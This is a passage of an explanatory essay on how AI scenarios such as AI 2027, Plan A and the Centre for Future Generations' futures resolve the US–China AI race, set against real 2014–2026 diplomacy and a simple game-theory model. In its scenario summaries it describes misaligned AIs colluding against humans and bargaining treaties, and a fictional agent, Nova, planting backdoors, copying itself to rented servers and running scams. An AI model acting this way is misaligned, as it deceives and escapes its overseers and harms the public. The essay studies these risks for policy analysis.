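# How AI scenarios settle the US–China rivalry: bilateral deals, verification, joint projects and treaties negotiated by AIs

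## The race and the ways scenarios end it

A narrative AI scenario is a dated story about how artificial intelligence might develop. It follows the decisions of invented companies and unnamed presidents, and their consequences, over months or years. Strategic planners have long used such stories in energy, defence and other fields. US Vice President JD Vance read the best known AI scenario, according to Axios' *First look*. Many AI scenarios centre on a contest between the United States and China to build the most powerful AI, and many resolve it with a settlement. A settlement here means any arrangement that ends or limits the contest, such as a treaty with inspectors or a bargain negotiated between two AIs.

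How much a reader can learn from such a settlement depends on why it was written. The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit research group, published *AI 2027* in April 2025 as a forecast. Its five authors, including the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote it one period at a time by asking what would happen next. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and their stated goal was predictive accuracy. The group's *AI 2040*, usually called by its subtitle, Plan A, followed in July 2026. The group describes it as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In it, American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Superintelligence here means AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work; since September 2026 the US government has used "super intelligence" more loosely, for AI in general.

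In practice, scenarios mix prediction with recommendation. *AI 2027* has two endings. The first to be written was the one judged most plausible, in which the race continues and the AI eventually kills everyone. The second, a "slowdown" ending, shows how humans might stay in control from the same bad starting point. It includes a deal with China, but *AI 2027* warns that it doesn't recommend this path either, so the deal is neither its best guess nor its advice. *Plan A* assumes that America acts wisely but requires every other country to behave believably, as a contributor explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). It therefore assumes that America offers the deal and tries to show that China would accept it.

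### Why so many of the stories are about a race

The scenarios usually assume that AI will do AI research, so a lead of a few months can grow as a company's models speed up the work of building their successors. In AI 2027, the leading American company, the fictional OpenBrain, is two months ahead of its Chinese rival DeepCent by August 2027. OpenBrain's AIs make its research 25 times faster, while DeepCent's make its research ten times faster. Both governments conclude that a small gap in AI capabilities now will lead to a critical gap in military power later.

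When OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that their newest model is working against them, they ask the company to shelve it. The counterargument is that a pause could hand the lead to China. The story branches at this decision, and in the race ending a joint committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to carry on. The AI Futures Project concludes more generally that a race to superintelligence ends "in war, a deal, or effective surrender".

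The United States and China dominate the scenarios because they are the two countries with the means to build frontier AI. Almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025, according to Carnegie Endowment (2026). China is the only other country with well-resourced laboratories trying to build frontier AI, according to *2028* (2026), a pair of scenarios from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models.

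### What a deal would have to control

Compute is the processing power that trains and runs AI, and specialised chips in data centres supply most of it. Researchers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single steps of arithmetic. AI 2027 puts the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and its fictional companies later build data centres for training runs hundreds of times larger. Training creates or changes a model, while inference runs a finished model to produce output, as when a chatbot answers a customer. A government that wants to slow AI development without switching off the AI already in use would therefore try to limit training and leave most inference alone.

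Verification lets one party check that another is keeping an agreement without having to trust it. Treaty designers are drawn to compute because outsiders may be able to count it. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount of compute, its split between training and inference, and the rough location of chips among the things inspectors could check now or in the near future. Checking is easier because only a few companies own enough compute to matter. What inspectors can check affects which deals are possible, because states are much more likely to agree on rules they can reliably verify, as *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) notes.

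A misaligned AI is one whose goals differ from those its developers intended. In AI 2027, misalignment arises because training mostly rewards the model for succeeding at hard tasks, and checks its honesty only where someone can tell an honest answer from a merely plausible one. The model comes to treat its rules as annoying constraints on its work. Misalignment gives rival governments a shared danger and so a reason to talk, but it also makes their AI systems' advice on which agreements to sign hard to trust.

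### Five kinds of ending

The endings fall into five kinds, though some stories combine them.

- A verified bilateral deal. In Plan A the two governments track down nearly all AI chips, move them to data centres that both sides can audit, and then raise a common limit on AI capability in step.
- A deal that hardware enforces. In AI 2027's slowdown ending the two countries switch to chips that will run only what their treaty permits, so that neither has to rely on the other's word.
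- A joint project. Nations could hand the most advanced development to a single international body and outlaw it everywhere else, an option that *Verification methods for international AI agreements* describes. The scenarios mostly stop short of this. In one story from the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, a set of five futures from a European think tank, countries pool their safety research and keep their AI companies.
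- A treaty that AIs negotiate. Both endings of AI 2027 contain one: in the race ending the two countries' misaligned AIs agree to support each other against the humans, and in the slowdown ending the American AI buys the Chinese AI's cooperation with resources in deep space. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) adds more parties, with two American rivals only a month behind OpenBrain.
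- No deal. One side gets far enough ahead to set the terms, as in the scenario that Anthropic hopes for, or each holds the other back by threats, which may include sabotage of data centres.

### The Centre for Future Generations' five futures

The Centre for Future Generations built its scenarios from nine yes-or-no questions about the world, including whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold and whether the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one. The answers can be combined in 512 ways. The team discarded the combinations it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest and took comments from outside experts. The cut-off for content was April 2025. The Centre does not present the scenarios as predictions.

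One of the discarded combinations was an arms race without automated AI research, on the reasoning that governments would not then treat AI as a national security priority. Two of the published scenarios fit this reasoning. In "Plateau", the technology hits its limits, and by 2027 policymakers no longer expect it to give them a decisive military edge. In "Big AI", a few American firms dominate, China falls more than a year behind because it lacks chips, and Beijing stops short of a full arms race. Neither scenario needs a settlement, because the deals in other scenarios solve a problem that arises only if AI speeds up its own development enough for a lead of months to matter. "Take-off" assumes that it does. In its darker ending, misaligned AIs with conflicting goals have taken over the bargaining, and they agree to build a joint successor.

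"Diplomacy", the future that ends in agreement between Washington and Beijing, begins with an accident. In September 2027 a fictional company, FrontierAI, releases a personal agent called Nova. Months earlier, while helping engineers with cybersecurity, the model had slipped backdoors into the company's systems. When a user presses it for quick profits from cryptocurrency, Nova finds one of the backdoors, copies itself to rented servers and starts running scams. These bring in about $140,000 before the company and US Cyber Command shut the copies down. Although the sum is small, the incident frightens the public. The US President calls on American companies to pause deployments, a summit in Washington raises money for alignment research, and the American and Chinese leaders set up a hotline.

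A bilateral deal comes only after a second shock, in February 2029, when the most cautious American developer announces that it can no longer contain the risks of its newest model. Its filters catch 95% of attempts to get round the safeguards, but a single success could help terrorists make a bioweapon. The company asks both governments to ban models above a certain capability, including those that developers keep in-house. The President's advisers disagree about whether AI or China is the greater threat. A treaty would also leave each side afraid of the other's secret projects, because the verification hardware is not ready. The two leaders settle for a narrower deal over the hotline. They will stop their companies from releasing more capable models, tighten data-centre security and ban open-source models trained with more than 10²⁷ FLOP, but they will not ban internal development.

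The deal covers public releases but not training, because anyone can notice a release, while a training run in a guarded building is very hard to detect. It therefore does not address half of the developer's warning, that humans could lose control of a system while training it. The deal also falls well short of the centre's own definition of a multilateral AI safety agreement, which requires at least 20 countries or regions and binding limits on development.

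The two endings of "Diplomacy" differ mostly because of scientific luck. In "Licensed utopia", FrontierAI learns to detect deception inside a model in October 2029, and about six months later researchers have a reliable fix for scheming. A treaty to license advanced AI comes only after these advances, signed by the United States, the European Union, China and dozens of other countries. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, expands to enforce it with audits and site visits, and licensed companies pay a 25% tax that the members share. The story leaves open how inspectors would find an undeclared site. In "Unstable pause", the science goes badly. New models no longer reason in readable text, and the agreement itself slows safety work because its ban on releases keeps outside researchers from studying the new models. In July 2031 a new American president lets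 FrontierAI run research agents for a twelve-month pilot. China does the same within days, and generals on both sides treat it as a race.

In the remaining future, "Arms race", China's president offers a mutual pause on military AI in July 2028, tied to the question of Taiwan. Washington refuses because it could not check compliance. One ending is a war. In the other, a Chinese blockade of Taiwan leads to a nuclear standoff, and the United States accepts a pause on selected military programmes. This pause is no easier to verify than the one it refused, but having no deal has become more dangerous. China also drops key tariffs and guarantees supplies of critical minerals, while the United States forgoes further export restrictions on AI hardware. Third-party auditors arrive only after the truce, and new methods of improving models soon make covert training look much like ordinary customer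 use.

### Anthropic's two versions of 2028

On 14 May 2026, Anthropic published two scenarios that present an American lead as a source of safety. Both describe the world in 2028, but they differ in whether US policymakers act before then.

Anthropic argues that an advantage in chips compounds, because more computing power lets a laboratory run more experiments, which yield better algorithms. It cites an analysis of company roadmaps in which Huawei produces 4% as much total processing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Chinese laboratories nevertheless stay within months of the frontier. Anthropic attributes this to their talent, smuggled chips, rented time on restricted chips in other countries, and "distillation attacks", in which thousands of fraudulent accounts collect the answers of American models to train Chinese ones. If Washington closes these channels, the company thinks,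 it may lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months, and China would not match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. If Washington does not, the Chinese models of 2028 would be only a few months behind, Chinese industry and the army would adopt them faster, and cheap Chinese data centres would spread through poorer countries.

Close competition undermines safety because companies release models without prudent testing and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic presents evidence that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. Only three of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025, and under a common technique for defeating safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American reference models. These figures show weaker safeguards, but they don't establish whether American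 companies, which also race one another, would use a longer lead to be careful. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, because it sells the kind of model that distillation copies.

Anthropic rejects the word "race" because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good. AI 2027 assumes something close to such a line, at the point where one country's AI gives it a decisive military advantage. Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts on safety and expects them to go best when America is well ahead. In its favourable scenario, that lead gives Washington leverage over Beijing on AI governance and trade, but the scenario ends without describing the terms of any agreement or any inspections.

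In the AI Futures Project's race ending, by contrast, an American lead works against a deal. Late in 2027, China is three months behind and offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?" and he nods. Plan A relies on the same asymmetry, since China accepts its deal partly because an enforced tie is better than losing. A lead gives the country behind a reason to sign but weakens the leading country's reasons to do so. For Anthropic's lead to produce an agreement, the American government would have to want something from Beijing badly enough to accept limits while it was winning. That is possible, particularly if it had begun to fear American AI, but the scenario does not show it happening.

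### Four questions for any settlement

Four questions apply to each of these endings. Why would each government sign, including the one that is ahead? How would each check the other's data centres, including any it doesn't know about? What happens if one side cheats, and how long would the cheater need to gain a decisive advantage? And who negotiates the terms: leaders on a hotline, their diplomats, or AI systems that may have goals of their own?

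## How talks begin, in the scenarios and in fact

In the scenarios, governments start to negotiate when something frightens them or when they stop believing that racing will end well. In the Centre for Future Generations' "Diplomacy", a runaway agent called Nova frightens the two governments into a summit and a hotline in 2027, but their leaders agree on limits only after a second shock 17 months later. In AI 2027's slowdown ending, evidence of misalignment first changes American policy, and OpenBrain slows down in October 2027. The United States and China conclude their deal the following July. In Plan A, the American government offers a deal because it has lost confidence in racing.

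In the scenarios, talks take months at most once both sides want an agreement. Real governments have occasionally moved as fast. After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Washington and Moscow took eight months to agree on a hotline and ten to sign a ban on nuclear tests everywhere but underground. The crisis sped up the test ban, but the two sides had been negotiating one since 1958 and already knew that inspections were the main obstacle. They avoided the problem by leaving out underground tests, which were the hardest to detect from abroad.

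The United States and China have talked about AI on and off since 2024. Their earlier agreement on hacking suggests how a deal without inspectors might fare.

### The 2015 accord on hacking

In May 2014 American prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, and by the summer of 2015 the Obama administration was preparing sanctions. Before a state visit to Washington that September, Xi Jinping sent his security chief, Meng Jianzhu, to negotiate. About two weeks later, on 25 September, Xi and Obama announced that neither government would carry out or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets to help its own companies. They also promised to answer each other's requests for help with investigations and set up a ministerial dialogue with a hotline.

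The accord did not ban ordinary espionage. Hackers had recently stolen US government personnel records on more than 20 million people, a theft that American officials blamed on China. The new rule would not have prohibited it.

No inspectors checked compliance, so outsiders had to infer it from the break-ins victims noticed. The security company FireEye reported in June 2016 that intrusions by suspected Chinese groups had fallen by about 90% in two years. However, the fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the accord, and FireEye thought reforms inside the Chinese military had contributed to it. Some of the remaining hackers may also have become harder to catch. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said publicly that China had gone well beyond the limits of the agreement. A month later the Justice Department charged two men with stealing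 commercial secrets in association with China's Ministry of State Security.

So a specific threat quickly produced a promise, which probably held in part for a year or two. It would be harder to tell whether China was keeping a similar agreement on AI, because a Chinese training run leaves no traces on American computers, as theft from them does.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Joe Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 that their governments would hold talks on AI. Officials met once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The American delegation, led by officials from the National Security Council and the State Department, wanted to discuss the risks of advanced systems and raised China's misuse of AI. The Chinese delegation, led by the head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, objected to American restrictions on Chinese technology and argued for the United Nations as the main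 forum for governing AI. The two governments issued separate accounts and announced no second round.

Washington thought the two sides could discuss safety separately from export controls. Beijing disagreed, and the disagreement has continued through the 2026 talks.

The two leaders did agree on one sentence that year, affirming in Lima on 16 November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had already made that commitment for their own arsenals in 2022. The Lima statement included no means of verification, and it is hard to see what an inspector could look at to confirm that a person makes the decision. Both governments also gave up little by agreeing, as neither had shown any wish to delegate the decision to a machine. Still, both published the statement, which makes it a useful standard for judging later claims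 of agreement.

### Beijing, May 2026

Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, and accounts differ on what the visit achieved on AI. During the summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides were discussing "guardrails" for AI, according to The Pioneer's *Donald Trump claims fantastic trade deals with China during Beijing talks* (2026). Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) said the meeting had put AI issues on a more pragmatic footing.

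The May summit seems to have produced a conversation about AI and perhaps an understanding that there would be more, but the official texts don't show a commitment to do or refrain from anything in particular. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), a fact sheet issued on 17 May, leads with an agreement to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability" and an invitation to Xi to visit Washington. In July, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian said that China would work with the United States to carry out the leaders' "important consensus" on AI, as Eastmoney reported in *外交部：愿在人工智能领域落实好中美元首重要共识* (2026). He did not say what they had agreed. When the two governments later announced a standing dialogue on AI, both presented it as a product of Xi's visit to Washington in September.

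### Washington, September 2026

AI returned to the agenda through the trade talks. Negotiators discussed it during consultations on economic and trade issues on the weekend before Xi's visit (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). The American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Bessent led this work for the United States. That probably helped the talks move quickly, because the trade negotiators already met often, but it also kept AI safety close to the bargaining over tariffs and chips.

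Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, his first to the United States since the one that produced the hacking accord. The two governments agreed on a regular dialogue about AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) notes that the channel reminded some observers of the Cold War "red telephone". China's official list of eight outcomes, Xinhua's *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026), includes both agreements in its seventh point.

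The American and Chinese texts match in substance and differ in wording.

| | White House | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence", a term to which it says both sides agreed | "Artificial intelligence" |
| Purpose of the dialogue | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next round | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For AI incidents |
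| Definition of an incident | None | None |

The two texts use different names but probably describe the same channel, because the Trump administration uses "superintelligence" to mean AI in general. A channel limited to superintelligence in the scenarios' stricter sense would have nothing to report yet. When a reporter asked about the American term, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry replied that China respected the American wording, according to Yangcheng Pai's *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026). The spokesperson did not say that China would adopt the term, and Chinese texts have continued to use "artificial intelligence".

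Officials disagreed more in how they explained the agreement. In the account by China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, *开辟大国相处正确之道 书写中美关系历史新篇* (2026), Xi tells Trump that both countries have the ability and the duty to keep AI under human control, and that each should play to its strengths "rather than guard against each other". The quoted phrase is probably a complaint about American technology restrictions. Wang also said that the leaders had agreed to work together to prevent the misuse of AI, a goal that neither government's summary of the dialogue mentions.

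The American interpretation was more defensive. Stan reported that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control". ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

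### What Beijing wanted from the November round

The clearest Chinese agenda for the next round of talks comes from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster. In its *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, people involved on the Chinese side say that time ran short in September and that the two governments left the specific issues for November. The account then sets out what it thinks the talks should settle.

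It begins with definitions, because the two governments cannot coordinate on "major risks" or "serious loss of control" if they mean different things by them. It then turns to the incident channel, which would need rules on which events a government must report, how quickly, in how much detail, and what happens if one side fails to report. Without reports, it argues, nobody can build a record of cases and learn how the risks develop. Finally, it calls for placing AI governance in a wider framework that gives more countries a voice, which is close to what Kratsios had ruled out.

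These proposals are fairly detailed for a commentary in state media, and they go further than anything the two governments have published. But Yuyuan Tantian is not the foreign ministry, and the account does not establish that Chinese officials would accept a penalty for failing to disclose their own accidents. It also reports a suggestion by California state senator Jerry McNerney that California could build trust and test rules with China while the federal government moves more slowly. California can regulate companies headquartered there, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, but it cannot change export controls or speak for the American military.

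In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese financial magazine Caixin, Gilad Abiri argues that the talks should next cover what developers must do before they release a system. The two countries would then move from warning each other about accidents to preventing them, and the proposal overlaps with what Washington said it wanted.

### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen summit

In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the US wanted the dialogue to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. He expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command, and he confirmed the plan for a direct channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)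 and ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). ChinaTechNews also reported that the plan contained no commitment to slow AI development.

Six days later, and three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips. The new rules also reach overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. On the same day, a reporter in Beijing asked the foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning about an agreement on AI supply chains that the United States had signed with nine other countries. She said that AI belonged to all humanity and that nobody should divide the field by ideology or form closed, exclusive circles (Zeng, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*, 2026).

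Trump and Xi met on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) leaders' meeting. According to China's official readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should strengthen coordination against the security risks of AI and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Trump called for more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. They agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that at the APEC meeting Trump also spoke against global rules that could constrain AI.

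The most specific claim about Shenzhen came from the US side a day later. Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions, and that "the SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". He counted this among the trip's main achievements, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

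This would go well beyond Lima if both governments held to it, because it would cover conventional weapons as well as nuclear ones. But in Xinhua's readout, Xi speaks of human control over AI in general, and the readout mentions no agreement on military use. Wang Yi's briefing on the summit, in Xinhua's *中方如何评价中俄美元首会晤，王毅回应* (2026), doesn't mention one either. Trump and Xi also signed a declaration with Vladimir Putin that day, published in Xinhua's *中俄美元首和平宣言* (2026). It repeats that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promises talks on reducing nuclear risks, but contains nothing on AI.

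Bessent's wording is also ambiguous. In one sentence he referred to both "any" military decisions and "major" actions, and he defined neither. A human could be involved in a decision by approving a list of targets that a program has drawn up, or by spending a day checking each target. Neither side has explained how the pledge would work, as Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Until Beijing publishes the same commitment, the pledge is best treated as an American description of what the two men said to each other. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails", but this claim is weaker still because Xinhua's readout does not include the phrase.

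It is also unclear whether the promised November exchange took place. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, and the presidents did discuss AI there. But neither the Chinese accounts of the summit nor Bessent's interview afterwards mentions a session between the officials responsible, and on 24 November Caixin still described the next round as planned for that month. The officials may have met quietly in Shenzhen or in the last week of November, but they have not published agreed definitions or procedures for the incident channel.

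The two militaries have their own talks. A working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November and, according to China's defence ministry, discussed how to avoid misunderstanding and miscalculation (Global Times, *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels*, 2026). The ministry did not mention AI, but this group might still be a more natural place than a Treasury-led dialogue to work out what counts as human involvement in a military decision.

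### What the two governments have not agreed

The incident channel resembles the hotline that the leaders set up after the Nova incident in "Diplomacy". It is encouraging that the real governments agreed on theirs as part of routine summit business, while in the story it takes a public scandal. But the channel so far lacks most of what it would need in an emergency.

The alert channel has no threshold for reporting. Nova's frauds, for example, are minor crimes but an alarming sign of what a model can do, and under the September texts a government could reasonably decide either way about reporting them. It would also have reasons to stay silent, since a report could reveal how capable its newest models are or embarrass one of its leading companies. Bessent has said that either side should be able to send prompt warnings of serious incidents, but as of 17 November public statements did not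 specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

The governments also have not accepted, even in principle, any limit on development, such as a cap on the size of training runs or a ban on a kind of model. Even the weak deal in "Diplomacy" requires more of the two countries than anything they have signed.

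The settlements in the scenarios all need some way of checking a promise, whether by inspectors, hardware or the AIs themselves. The real talks have produced no limits, so there is nothing to inspect, and neither government has proposed letting the other's experts into a data centre. The most intrusive idea under discussion is an exchange of methods for testing models, which each side would then apply to its own.

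### Chips for safety

One suggestion for getting more out of Beijing is for the United States to relax its export controls on advanced AI chips if China accepts safety measures, such as tests before release or limits on the most dangerous models. Chinese officials have objected to the controls since Geneva, and relaxing them would give those officials a reason to sign an agreement that limits their freedom of action.

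The Carnegie paper rejects trading chips for safety promises, and events in 2026 offer some support for its position. A chip works for years after delivery, but a government's promise to test its models can be abandoned overnight, and Washington currently has no way to tell whether Beijing has done so. Extra chips would also make Chinese models more capable, increasing the risks that the safety promises were meant to contain.

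It is also unclear how much Beijing would offer in return for American chips. The best chip that Chinese companies may buy under licence is Nvidia's H200, a second-tier product, and Bessent said after Shenzhen that they had ordered few because China was building up its own industry, according to AsiaOne. If he is right, Beijing would offer little for the chips that Washington is willing to sell. It would presumably offer more for the best ones, but selling those would erode America's technological lead, which Bessent regards as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

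The trade also treats safety as a favour to the United States. But Xi has said repeatedly that AI must stay under human control, and a Chinese model that escaped from its developers would threaten China first. If Washington made concessions in return for precautions that Beijing has its own reasons to take, Chinese negotiators would learn to withhold them until someone made an offer.

These arguments weigh more heavily against selling chips in return for unverified promises than against a larger deal in which China accepts burdensome limits that the United States can check. Few governments would give up part of their AI programme without getting something in return, and access to hardware is one of the few things Washington can offer that Beijing wants. The Trump administration has also shown that chip controls are open to negotiation. It eased the rules on the H200 during the de-escalation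 in which China suspended its export controls on rare earths and other critical minerals until November 2026, according to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*.

### Using the dialogue to prepare verification

The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, proposes a different use for the talks, which is to prepare ways of verifying a treaty before the two governments want one. The history of the nuclear test ban suggests why this could matter. In the summer of 1958, American, British and Soviet scientists met in Geneva with colleagues from allied countries to study how countries might detect each other's nuclear tests. Although their governments had not agreed to stop testing, the scientists sketched a worldwide network of more than 160 monitoring posts and showed which explosions would be easy to detect and which would not. Five years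 later, after the Cuban missile crisis had changed the politics, negotiators could write a treaty that covered only the detectable explosions.

AI experts could do similar work within the existing dialogue. The exchange on testing that Bessent described would let each side learn how the other measures dangerous capabilities, and agreed definitions of a serious incident would also be useful in a later treaty. The experts could then ask how one country might confirm the size of a training run in the other without learning the contents of the model. None of this would require either government to accept a limit, so it is compatible with Trump's opposition to global rules and with Beijing's wish for more regular contact.

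The approach has drawbacks. Officials who explain how they would detect cheating also help the other side evade detection, and a long technical exchange can give governments an excuse to postpone decisions. Kratsios's warning about drift suggests that some in Washington would see even a joint study as a first step towards regulation. But in the scenarios, negotiators have only months between the shock and the signing of a deal, which is too little time to invent an inspection system. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they will also have to decide the future of their tariff truce.

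## What each side gives and gets

A settlement has to leave both governments better off than if the race continued, and each has to expect to lose more than it gains by cheating. Two detailed proposals, Plan A and a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), try to meet these conditions on very different terms. MIRI is an American nonprofit that wants to halt progress towards superintelligence.

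### A game with two players

Suppose the United States and China each choose between restraint and racing, with arbitrary payoffs chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. If both hold back, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 1, because both spend heavily and risk losing control of their AI. If one secretly races while the other holds back, the one that races gets 4 and the other gets 0.

| | China holds back | China races |
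|---|---|---|
| America holds back | 3 each | America 0, China 4 |
| America races | America 4, China 0 | 1 each |

If nobody checks, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the other side keeps the deal, and 1 instead of 0 if the other side races. Both sides therefore race and get 1 each. This is a commitment problem, because both prefer the deal but neither can credibly promise to keep it.

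Inspections can remove the incentive to cheat. Suppose inspectors catch a cheat with probability p, and both sides then return to racing, which gives each a payoff of 1. A cheat who isn't caught gets 4, so the average payoff from cheating is 4 − 3p. Complying gives 3, which is better when p is greater than 1/3. The deal would therefore hold even if inspectors missed six in ten violations.

AI may be a harder case, because a secret project that reached superintelligence first might give its owner a decisive advantage. If that advantage is worth 20, cheating yields an average of 20 − 19p, and complying is better only when the chance of detection, p, is greater than 17/19, or about 89%. For a prize of any size V, the required chance is (V − 3)/(V − 1), which approaches 100% as V grows. Harsher penalties lower the required chance only modestly. If a cheat who was caught got 0 instead of 1, it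 would fall from 33% to 25% for the small prize and from 89% to 85% for the large one.

The AI Futures Project puts the chance that a secret project would win in Plan A at less than 10%, and concludes that cheating would not be worthwhile. In the game, a government that values victory at 20 gains from cheating once the chance of success passes 2/19, or about 10.5%. The two figures are close by coincidence, but they suggest that the margin against cheating could be thin. A government that valued victory at 30 would cheat for a 7% chance of success.

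### What the game leaves out

The game assigns both countries the same values. But a government that expects to win the race will value racing at more than 1. If Washington valued it at 4, it would refuse to sign even if inspectors caught every violation, because restraint is worth only 3.

The game also assumes that the winner controls what it has built. Fear of misaligned AI would reduce how reliably inspectors need to detect cheating. For example, if a government saw a 50% chance that its superintelligence would turn on it and leave it with nothing, a prize of 20 would be worth 10 on average, and the required chance of detection would fall from 89% to 78%.

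The game also makes detection look simpler than it would be. Real inspectors would find ambiguous evidence, sometimes accuse an innocent party and perhaps detect cheating too late to stop it. The victim might also ignore their findings.

### Plan A's bargain

In Plan A, AI dominates the 2028 American presidential election, and the government adopts a plan for AI in 2029. By then, according to Astral Codex Ten, several "Mythos moments" have convinced the government that it has lost control of events. (The name comes from Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of unknown software flaws in spring 2026.) China could take the lead if the United States slowed down alone, so the president proposes that the two countries regulate AI together.

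Chinese leaders in the scenario share some of the American worries. They think AI is moving too fast and disrupting society, and they cannot rule out extinction. They would also rather accept an enforced tie than lose. According to scenario passages reproduced in *A short summary of AI 2040*, the United States leads in both AI capability and compute by 2029, and its extra compute will widen the gap.

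The two governments begin by declaring their compute and pausing all new training runs while they negotiate. Companies can keep running their existing models. The governments also take joint control of new chips. This is feasible because only a few companies design them, such as Nvidia and Huawei, and only a few make them, such as TSMC in Taiwan and SMIC in China. These companies may ship only to licensed customers, and both countries send auditors to the factories. Existing chips move to audited data centres, though the scenario assumes a determined cheat could hide a small share.

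When training resumes, OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba, DeepSeek and others still build the models, but they must stay under the common ceiling on capability, which starts to rise in the early 2030s. Developers must also publish their algorithms and training methods, which the scenario calls "total research transparency". They do not publish the weights (the numbers that make up a finished model), because a secret project could use them and anyone who has them can remove the model's safeguards.

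Open research is probably the biggest concession for the United States. Kokotajlo said on the 80,000 Hours Podcast (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026) that Plan A deliberately lets other companies and countries catch up, because he thinks it would be terrible for a few chief executives or one president to control the most capable AI. The United States would give up much of its lead, but it could watch Chinese research and slow its own companies without losing to China. China would give up secrecy, and with it the hope of a surprise breakthrough, in return for American algorithms and time to use them.

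In the mid-2030s the two countries stop raising the ceiling on AI capabilities, at about the level of the best human experts. Millions or even billions of AIs at that level then work on alignment inside guarded data centres, while AIs from other companies and countries monitor them. The economy grows so fast that the countries also bargain over growth rates. If two equal economies grew by 150% and 100% a year, the faster one would be about nine times the size of the other after a decade. The countries therefore agree to a limit of one doubling a year. Other governments join, accepting little say over the rules in exchange for access to the AIs and a share of the new wealth.

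Around 2040, once researchers are very confident that the AIs are aligned, governments give them the final say over decisions such as whether to launch nuclear weapons. Human leaders still make ordinary policy. Superintelligence follows soon afterwards.

Kokotajlo imagines an ongoing arrangement rather than a single treaty signed by two leaders. He compares it to the US–Soviet alliance in the Second World War, when hundreds of officials were in constant contact and the Soviet Union was spying on the Manhattan Project.

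### The authors' odds

Plan A puts the chance that it or something like it will happen at 5–20%, according to Rodriguez and Cox. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, says individual authors' estimates range from 3% to 15%. He also cites the project's estimate that the agreement would have about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years.

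Even if the world adopts Plan A, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe, which he likens to "playing Russian roulette with everyone". He supports the plan because he thinks the alternatives are worse. Under current conditions, he thinks advanced AIs would more likely than not turn on people.

### MIRI's draft treaty

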